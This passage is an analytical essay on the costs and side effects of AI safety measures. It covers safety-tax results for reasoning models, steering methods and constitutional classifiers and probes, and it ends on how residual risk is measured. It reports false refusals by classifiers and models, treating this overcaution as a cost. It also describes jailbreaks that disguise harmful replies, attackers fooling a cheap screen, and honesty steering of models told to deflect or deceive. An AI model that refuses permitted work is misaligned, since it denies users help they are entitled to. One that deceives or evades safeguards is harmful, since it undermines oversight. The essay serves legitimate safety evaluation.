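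The smallest drop is the most convincing. On MATH500, SafeChain increased the number of wrong answers from 42 to 63. Under the paired test that Kübler and colleagues describe, a loss this large would happen by chance less than 3 times in 100, even in the least favourable case, where the two sets of wrong answers do not overlap. The test allows for luck in the choice of questions but not in the training run, and a second run might have produced a larger or smaller loss.

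The experiment did not count false refusals either, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the model refusing harmless exam questions.

### The other two models

The team repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, this time measuring reasoning on GPQA alone.

| Model | Safety training | GPQA | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | none | 55.56 | 50.7 |
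| | SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.1 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | none | 49.49 | 29.5 |
| | SafeChain | 41.41 | 30.5 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.85 | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers on all three models and lowered their GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points.

SafeChain was far less consistent. It lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by one point, or two of the 198 questions, but reduced its harmful score by only 8.6 points. It lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8 points without reducing its harmful score, which rose from 29.5 to 30.5. That rise is ten answers in a thousand and could easily be chance. Because the harmful score did not fall, there is no ratio of reasoning lost to harm reduced to calculate for LIMO32B. On these two measures, the original LIMO32B is the better choice.

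The 8-point loss amounts to only 16 questions, so it is less certain than it sounds. If 60 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a net loss of at least 16 would happen by chance about 3 times in 100, or about 6 times in 100 if 98 answers changed.

*Safety Tax* concludes that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. I would claim only that the trade-off appeared with two datasets at one learning rate and one training length, with no ordinary reasoning problems in the safety training data. SafeChain's creators may also have been right about their own models, since the Georgia team used only a subset of the SafeChain data.

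### What causes the loss

The oldest explanation is forgetting. Training on a narrow set of examples changes weights that the model also uses for other work, and nothing in those examples corrects the damage. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with it by mixing the original training task back in. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, describes a later remedy from Lin and colleagues (2024), who measured how much task performance models gave up for a higher alignment reward in RLHF. Their best compromise came from averaging each weight in the model before RLHF with the same weight afterwards:

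$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the old model, and α = 1 gives the new one. A developer can try any value in between without further training, so tracing the whole trade-off curve takes little compute. Lin and colleagues also tried a different α for each layer.

A newer explanation is that the safety reasoning in training examples may read quite unlike anything the model being trained would write, because developers usually take it from a different model or from people. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspect that this mismatch causes most of the loss in ability. That would explain why SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's abilities so little, since SafeChain's reasoning came from a larger DeepSeek model.

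Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it is trained on them. The model rewrites the reasoning and the answer separately. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the task instead of doing it, DGR keeps the original text. Xie and colleagues tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller version of s1.1-32B, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests.

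| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth with STAR-1. With DirectRefusal, it also raised unsafe responses on one jailbreak test from 3 to 22 in 250. All three models still ended up 9 to 16 points below where they started, so the mismatch can explain at most part of the loss, unless the rewriting leaves much of the mismatch in place.

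Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of original safety examples and the share of rewritten ones. More original examples moved the model further from its starting behaviour and lowered its reasoning scores, while a larger share of rewritten examples had the opposite effect. This supports their explanation, but another explanation also fits the DirectRefusal result. That dataset repeats a fixed piece of thinking throughout, and rewriting probably makes it more varied, so the model may have benefited from the variety as much as from the familiar wording.

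They also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively. If that holds generally, much of the loss of ability in these experiments may come from training for much longer than the safety gain requires. The Georgia team used 1,000 examples and five epochs, and less training might have produced the same safety gain with a smaller loss.

The tests behind the DGR results allowed each model 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, so a change in score may partly reflect how long a model thinks. The amount of reasoning lost per point of safety gained also depends heavily on the safety test. R1-ACT, with its original examples, lowered the reasoning score by 36.7 points. It gained 60.1 points on the three main safety tests, a loss of 0.61 points of reasoning per point of safety. On BeaverTails, the source of the Georgia team's harmful questions, the harmful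 score fell only from 55.1 to 40.0, a loss of 2.4 points of reasoning per point of safety.

*SAVeR²* changes the training method instead of the examples, using reinforcement learning on safety prompts and reasoning problems together. For the reasoning rewards, a program can check the response, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running the code. For the safety rewards, another language model grades whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the response offers something useful. The paper calls all of these rewards "verifiable", but a model grader is easier to fool than a maths check.

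At each step, the method works out which change to the weights would most improve safety, *s*, and which would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of *s*:

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

Suppose *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−0.5, 0.87), which are 120° apart. The corrected step, (0, 0.87), keeps 87% of the safety step's length and no longer works against reasoning. The method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so there is less conflict to remove.

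The paper describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee covers only small steps, where the effect of a change is approximately linear. The baseline is also a problem because it is the model before any of this training, and the training includes extra practice at maths and coding. Suppose that practice alone would have raised a score from 60 to 66, but adding the safety work left it at 61. By the paper's definition the tax is zero, even though the safety work lowered the score by five points. A fairer baseline would be the same model with the same practice and no safety training.

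### The tax as an angle

Young offers a general account of why some kinds of safety training reduce a model's abilities more than others. A model represents whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction, *v*, makes the model safer, and that moving it in other directions improves particular abilities. Training can move the point only a limited distance, *B*.

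The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of *v* that lies among the ability directions:

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2$$

Here *v* has length 1, and P_C projects it onto the space that the ability directions span. With a single ability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α. If the two are at right angles, τ is zero and training can improve safety without touching the ability. For any change in ability Δ_C, the largest possible safety gain is

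$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

When α is again 120°, cos α is −0.5 and τ is 0.25. If the developer accepts no loss of ability, the largest safety gain is *B*√(1 − τ), or 0.87*B*, the same 87% as before. Giving up 0.1*B* of ability raises the gain to 0.91*B*, and reaching the maximum of 1.00*B* means giving up 0.5*B*. In this example, most of the safety gain requires no loss of ability, and the last part requires the largest loss. The jump in lost ability between SafeChain and DirectRefusal follows a similar pattern, though two datasets are far too few to test the formula.

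Because the tax rate τ squares the overlap, it doesn't show whether a safety gain raises or lowers ability. An angle of 60° also gives a τ of 0.25, but the safest move at that angle raises ability by 0.5*B*. Young writes that at an angle of zero the trade-off is "linear and unavoidable", but by the formula Δ_S equals Δ_C at zero, so safety and ability rise together. The trade-off Young describes occurs at 180°, where every safety gain reduces ability. Young allows for a negative tax elsewhere in the paper. Anyone using τ to predict a loss would need to check the sign of the overlap first.

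The same geometry describes several remedies. In it, null-space policy optimization loses no ability because it removes the part of a safety update that affects ability. Young notes drops of up to 2.67% in maths and coding, which could reflect abilities that the method's projection did not fully protect. Averaging two models moves along a straight line between them, but the best possible trade-offs lie on a curve outside that line, so Young expects averaging to be good but not optimal. Young also expects separate averages for each layer to help most when the angles differ a lot between layers.

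Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some abilities overlap with safety because the tasks are related, and this overlap remains in larger models. Others overlap only because many features are packed into limited space. If *m* unrelated abilities share a space of *d* dimensions, their accidental overlap adds about *m*/*d* to the tax rate. For 100 abilities, that is 2.4% in 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in 8,192. So a tax that levels off as models get wider reflects a real conflict between goals, rather than an engineering problem that shrinks with width. However, the accidental part won't shrink if the number of abilities grows as fast as the model.

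All of this assumes that safety and ability behave like straight lines in the model's internal space, so that a move twice as long has twice the effect. That is reasonable for small changes but much less plausible for training that lowers a model's MATH500 score from 91.6% to 48.8%. Young says that earlier results which fit the theory aren't evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. The better test is to measure the angles before safety training and see whether they predict which abilities decline.

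### Side effects of activation steering

Activation steering applies the same geometric idea directly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of its side effects. It covers 19 steering methods and four alternatives (two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning), tested on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2.

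Yang and colleagues tested how well steering methods made a model bring a given concept into its answers, using 500 concepts. A language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures tracked side effects, covering fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreaks and false refusals. Yang and colleagues converted each change to a share of that measure's full range and averaged the eleven. They ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths, which avoids the problem of comparing single settings.

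Stronger steering generally produced more of the concept and more side effects. A-PSR, the steering method that expressed the concept best, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, while the eleven measures worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges. The main alternative to steering was a short prompt, written by another language model, that told Gemma to include the concept. No steering method on either model both expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt and had fewer side effects.

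These are some of the results for the smaller model on English questions. All three columns use the 0-to-2 scale, and the losses are relative to the model with no steering.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
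| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (adds the average difference between examples) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

DiffMean, which is close to the textbook version of steering, produced a third of the prompt's effect and reduced fluency far more than the prompt did. Methods that learned their intervention through training generally did better than methods that calculated it from stored activations.

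The prompt does not dominate A-PSR, which expresses the concept more strongly. Both can be on the Pareto frontier, and a developer who needs the strongest effect might still choose steering. The prompt's place on the frontier is fairly robust to how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues recalculated the average side effect with a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method dominated the prompt. When they used weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

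A single average also hides disagreement between the measures. The ranking of methods by false refusals had little or no relation to most of the other rankings and was inversely related to some. Weak steering sometimes improved a score. On MMLU, some of these gains disappeared or became losses when the team reversed the steering direction, so they were probably not random noise. This fits Young's point that some directions can improve both safety and ability.

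These results may not apply directly to safety, for three reasons. The concepts were general topics rather than behaviours such as honesty or refusal. The task itself also caused some of the loss of relevance, because the prompts told the model to mention the concept even when it was unrelated to the question. Finally, to keep the comparison equal, the team applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is halfway through the larger model but more than three quarters of the way through the smaller one. If steering works best near the middle, this put those methods at a disadvantage on the smaller model.

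### A 16-point loss from honesty steering

One weakness of prompting, which the comparison did not test, is that an attacker may control the prompt. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues studied this case in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026). They told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and instructed it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. Then they steered the model towards honesty and had another model score its answers from 0 to 100.

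The comparison covered three methods. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary along the honesty direction. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves these tokens to a fixed target well inside the honest region, while Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves each one by an amount that depends on its distance from the boundary.

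| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2 |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | – |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The MMLU figure in the first row is for the model without steering. StTP restored the most honesty but lost 16.4 points on MMLU, more than the simple method it was meant to improve on, although the paper's summary says that both new methods preserve capabilities better.

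This happened because, on Llama, ordinary text with nothing dishonest in it often fell at or just over the boundary on the dishonest side, so StTP kept correcting tokens that needed no correction. Its corrections were also large, because the team had set the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example. For example, if the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 4.6, StTP moves a harmless token at −0.1 by 4.7, while StMP, at the strength the team used, moves it by 0.8. StMP also corrected harmless tokens, but its smaller corrections did much less damage to the model's abilities.

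StTP lowered MMLU by 0.31 points for each point of honesty gained, and StMP lowered it by 0.09. Moving from StMP to StTP gains another 15 points of honesty but loses 13.1 points of MMLU, or 0.87 per point. As with SafeChain and DirectRefusal, the stronger option's average loss per point understates how much capability is lost for the extra safety.

The loss varied with the model and the trait being steered. StTP preserved capability on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, and steering Llama towards compassion instead of honesty lowered its MMLU score by only about 4 points. The coherence score under honesty steering did little to reveal the loss, since a model can lose much of its knowledge and still write fluently. StTP scored 87 on coherence, compared with the normal 95, which met the team's requirement of at least 90% of the normal score.

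An unnoticed loss of ability can also make a safety result look better than it is. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play a version of Among Us, a game in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The team attributes the increase to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced capability. On Llama, that is roughly true of StMP but not of StTP, so some of the impostors' extra defeats with StTP may have come from playing worse.

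## Measuring compute, labour and false refusals

A classifier doesn't change the model's abilities, so comparing it with steering or fine-tuning means measuring its computation, delay and false refusals rather than changes in ability. Anthropic has published more about these effects than most developers, for two generations of the same system.

### One-off and per-request costs

Spreading a technique's one-off costs, including the pay of the people who design and attack it, over the expected number of requests puts them on the same scale as the costs that recur with use:

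$$\text{cost per request} = \frac{F}{N} + v$$

F is the one-off cost, N is the number of requests the technique will handle before the developer replaces it, and v is the cost it adds to each request. Suppose a round of safety fine-tuning costs $300,000 and adds nothing per request, while a classifier costs $100,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per request to run. After 200 million requests, both techniques have cost $300,000. The classifier is cheaper if the developer expects fewer requests than that, and fine-tuning is cheaper if the developer expects more.

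N is often the hardest number to estimate. It depends on both traffic and how long the technique stays in use. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model, but a separate classifier can guard several models in turn.

### What the first classifiers cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another scores Claude's reply as it is written and stops the reply if the score crosses a threshold.

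A prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The team then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were guarding. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The 23.7% is an estimate from Anthropic's prices to customers, not a measurement of computation. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the average prompt was 19,323 tokens long and the average reply 607. Between them, the two classifiers read each token once. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens that Sonnet read, $15 per million that it wrote, and $0.80 per million that Haiku read. These prices reproduce the estimate almost exactly:

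$$\frac{19{,}930 \times 0.80}{19{,}323 \times 3 + 607 \times 15} \approx 0.238$$

The classifiers add about 1.6 cents, or about 24%, to a request that costs 6.7 cents. The percentage depends on the traffic. With a 500-token prompt and a 1,500-token reply, they would add only about 7%, because Sonnet's output is expensive and the classifiers only process input. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the output classifier would run once on the finished reply instead of checking it token by token.

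During testing, Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties to people who tried to break the prototype. Running the later classifiers on about 6 million requests would cost the same amount at list prices, so for a large service the bounties are a trivial part of the total cost.

### How the later design saves computation

The redesign began as an attempt to stop attackers from disguising Claude's replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers had learned, for instance, to have Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the reply is unlikely to flag that term.

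The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches, as Claude writes it. This made the system harder to break but increased the classifiers' computation by 50%, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the replies instead of a smaller one.

To bring the cost down, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the full classifier. Passing an exchange on doesn't refuse it, so the screen can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The screen costs about a third as much per exchange as the full classifier. If the full classifier costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

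$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The system uses 43% as much compute as running the full classifier on everything, and the screen accounts for 33 of those 43 percentage points, or 77% of the total. If the screen passed nothing on, the system would still use 33%, so any large further saving had to come from a screen that used less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. They attribute a factor of 3 to a newer full classifier and a more efficient pipeline. Dividing that by the 0.43 gives a factor of about 7 rather than 5.4, so either the rounded inputs are fairly inaccurate or the simple formula leaves out some of the compute.

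The screen that used less compute was a linear probe. It multiplies the numbers inside the guarded model by learned weights and adds up the results to score each token. The model has already computed those numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

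In the final system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system scores those exchanges with a weighted combination of the probe (0.55) and the classifier (0.45), which does better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. If the probe's compute is negligible, the formula gives 0.055, an 18-fold reduction compared with running the classifier on everything.

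Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double the cost of a service. Their probe classifies the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

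The DeepMind work also shows how one-off compute and labour requirements can limit a technique that takes little compute to run. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have taken more than ten times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues instead designed new probes that handled long prompts better after training on short ones, which saved compute but took researchers' time.

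Screening also gives attackers a new target. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study of probes, that if an attacker gets the low-compute screen to classify a prompt as harmless, the stronger classifier never checks it. A screen whose savings were measured on ordinary traffic therefore needs a separate test against attackers who know about it.

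### Forty times cheaper than what?

Cunningham and colleagues describe their final system as 40 times cheaper. The comparison is with the exchange classifier, which cost 1.5 times as much as the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation itself, the saving is about 29-fold. Neither figure gives the cost as a share of running Claude, which is what a developer needs to know. Starting from the 2025 estimate of 23.7%, a rough conversion is

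$$\frac{23.7\% \times 1.5}{40} \approx 0.9\%$$

The table applies the same conversion to each design, using the relative compute figures that Cunningham and colleagues report. It lists 0.8% for the final system instead of 0.9% because the unrounded reduction is closer to 43-fold than 40-fold.

| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Converted to a share of the guarded model's cost | Refusals per million queries |
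|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23.7% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 380 |
| Two-stage screen | 27.8% | 6.6% | 360 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 0.8% | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, gives the overhead as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Some of the apparent close agreement is probably luck.

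The conversion assumes that the "previous generation" in the 2026 comparison used 23.7% as much compute as the guarded model, like the 2025 system. But the 2026 version used a smaller model to read replies, and the traffic or the way of counting also seems to have changed. Replies made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 sample, so having Haiku read them could hardly have raised compute use by 50%. Longer replies could explain the increase, as could rereading the prompt for each new batch of the reply.

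The percentages are also based on different guarded models. The 23.7% is a share of the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's 1% is a share of the cost of Claude Opus 4, for which it charged five times as much per token. A classifier that added 0.9% to Sonnet's cost would add only about 0.2% to Opus's if the traffic and the classifier's own cost stayed the same. Anthropic's figure is higher, so one or both evidently changed. I trust the conversion to show that the overhead is nearer 1% than 10%, but not to distinguish 0.5% from 1.5%.

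Part of the 40-fold saving also comes from the newer classifier and pipeline rather than from screening. If their factor of 3 carries over to the final system, the probe and the screening account for a factor of about 14. The same paper also reports a 100-fold saving for a probe-based screen compared with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange in a test dataset. In production, the 5.5% referral rate implies a saving of about 18-fold against that baseline.

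Outsiders can't settle these questions because developers treat the underlying numbers as commercial secrets. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give only illustrative figures for some of their methods, such as a probe that uses 0.1% as much computation as the model it guards, and say that the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

### False refusals per million requests

Refusal rates look small as percentages, so counts are helpful. A rate of 0.38% is 3,800 refusals per million, and 0.05% is 500. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two rates measure different things.

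Sharma and colleagues compared refusal rates with and without the classifiers on 5,000 conversations from real traffic, and the 0.38% is the increase they found. That is a difference of only 19 conversations, so from sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 6,000 refusals per million conversations.

Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that the rise was not statistically significant. This may understate the evidence that the classifiers increased refusals. If both systems handled the same conversations and Claude's replies were the same, adding classifiers could only add refusals. All 19 changes would then be new refusals, and the paired test from Kübler and colleagues would find the rise statistically significant.

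The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the final system would have refused. It comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on their decisions. (According to a chart caption in the same paper, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a shadow deployment.) The rate includes any requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the number of false refusals could be well below 500 per million.

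The units and subject matter also changed. The earlier figure counts conversations, which can contain many queries, and the classifiers behind it covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader set of weapons the prototype covered, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%, or 17,400 per million.

The last column of the table is a better basis for comparison, because the same team reported all four rates as the share of production queries refused. Refusals fell about 32% from the previous generation to the final system, from 730 to 500 per million. The two-stage system without a probe refused 360 per million. Adding the probe cut computation about eightfold but added 140 refusals per million, so a developer who cared only about those two measures could reasonably choose either version. The guarded models and dates differed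 between systems, and some of the gap in refusals may reflect differences in what people asked.

Refusals also affect some users much more than others, which an average doesn't show. On 1,000 chemistry questions from real users, the 2025 classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% that Claude had been willing to answer, about nine times the average rise of 0.38%. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU. A university chemistry department would therefore get much worse service than the average indicates.

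The harm done by a false refusal depends on what happens next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. A second check, which reasons before it decides, reviews the actions the first one flags and reduced the false refusal rate to 0.4%. It reads nearly the same text, so the system can reuse most of the first check's computation. However, the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a small test set.

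If errors were independent, a session of 100 such actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false block at an error rate of 0.4%. At 8.5%, a false block would be almost certain. Usually the agent tries another approach, so a false block may add only one retry and a few seconds. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and prompts a person. If nobody is there to respond, it ends the session, which can lose a whole night's work.

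A developer who can put a price on a false refusal can add it to v in the formula above. At $1 each, the 2025 classifiers' refusals would cost 0.38 cents per request, against 1.6 cents for computation. At 3.5% of that 1.6 cents, the final system's computation would cost about 0.06 cents, and its refusals would cost at most 0.05 cents. At $10 each, refusals would cost more than computation in both systems. Once computation is this cheap, a developer probably gains more from reducing false refusals than from making the classifier cheaper.

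### Delay

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind publications cited here don't report measured delays. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the feature may have a "small impact" on token use, cost and delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues discuss delay only qualitatively. A small classifier can check the prompt while the main model processes it, so it need not delay the reply. A two-stage system delays only the requests it passes to the second stage. If the reply must be checked, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, but a separate classifier always runs at least one step behind.

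Academic researchers have timed some systems on small models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that separate classifiers of 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check on a single consumer graphics card. A probe that shared the guarded model's computation added about 4 milliseconds.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning take much longer than those that reason internally. *RealGuard* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reasons internally with GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning out. The internal reasoner took 57 milliseconds and GuardReasoner took 792, a delay a user would notice if it came before every reply.

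Checks that run during the reply add a small delay to each token. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, or a little over a second for a 500-token reply. The user would see slightly slower text rather than one long pause. None of these timings shows how long the delay would be in a data centre that serves thousands of people at once from a much larger model.

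### Labour

Labour is even harder to compare. Leike guessed at the cost of developing InstructGPT without separating staff time from other expenses, and the Anthropic papers give no figure for staff time. The 2025 paper has 43 authors and the 2026 paper has 29, but author counts are a poor measure of labour because one author may have spent a year on the project and another a week.

Red-teaming is the best-documented labour. Sharma and colleagues estimate that outsiders spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (95% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. A bounty programme is cheap because most participants earn little or nothing. Hiring specialists for the same number of hours would cost several times as much.

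Training the classifiers may be a small part of the total cost. In the earlier study of probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each model with a single pass over about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Paying engineers to build the pipeline, connect it to the live service and update it as attackers find new methods probably costs more.

At list prices, the redesign saves about 1.5 cents per request compared with the 2025 system. If it took $5 million of labour, a figure invented for illustration, it would pay for itself after about 325 million requests. That would take about a month for a service with 10 million requests a day, but 27 years for a company with a million requests a month, which would do better to use another company's classifier.

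## Measuring the risk that remains

A developer can measure computation and refusals directly. Residual risk is harder to measure because most of the harm hasn't happened, so researchers count failures in tests and infer the risk from them.

### From test failures to harm

For deliberate misuse, the quantity a developer wants is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times c \times S$$

N is the number of harmful attempts people make, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, c is the chance that a successful attempt leads to harm that would not have happened anyway, and S is the severity of that harm.

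An attack success rate estimates only p, and only for the questions, attackers and definition of success used in the test. Applying it to real use means assuming that the judge recognises harmful answers, that the questions resemble what malicious users ask, and that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. For harm that an AI agent causes without anyone asking for it, N is the number of situations in which the agent could go wrong, which is even harder to estimate.

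Some of the unknowns cancel when two techniques are compared. If a technique halves p without changing N, c or S, it halves the expected harm, however large that is. But p is an average over many kinds of request, and techniques differ in which kinds they stop. Suppose a service receives 990 minor harmful requests, each doing 1 unit of harm if it succeeds, and 10 serious ones, each doing 1,000 units. Technique A blocks 90% of the minor requests and none of the serious ones. Technique B blocks half of the minor requests and nine of the ten serious ones. A's attack success rate is 10.9% and B's is 49.6%, but A leaves 10,099 units of harm and B leaves 1,495.

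The value of c also differs between attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Guessing gets about 25% on these four-option questions, so the model lost most of its expertise under the first jailbreak. An attack success rate can still count both attacks as equal successes. The team warns that the gap in accuracy suggests attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

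### What the judge and the questions contribute

Two results in the same paper show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the definition of a failure. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. In live red-teaming, the final system had one serious failure in about 198,000 queries, or 0.0005%, which is nearly 2,800 times lower. The systems differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from the counting. A single harmful answer is a failure in the stored data, whereas an attack in the live test must get answers to at least six of eight target questions, and the query total includes every abandoned draft.

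In both tests, a language model graded the answers against a rubric listing the key pieces of information for each question. In the live test, an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the rubric's criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. If the answer from the model without safeguards met ten criteria, an answer that met four would not count as harmful, although a knowledgeable attacker might be able to fill in the rest.

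*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

A scoring formula can also reward a model that exercises no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

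$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested had a lower F1.

Wang and colleagues then compared 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent measures whether it resists prompt injection. For R-Judge, the table gives the share of harmless records that the model classified as harmless. Higher scores are better in every column.

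| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the least capable models in the group, so it may have ranked first partly because it tried harmful tasks and failed. The three benchmarks test different behaviours, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to agree, and none of them alone can serve as an overall safety score.

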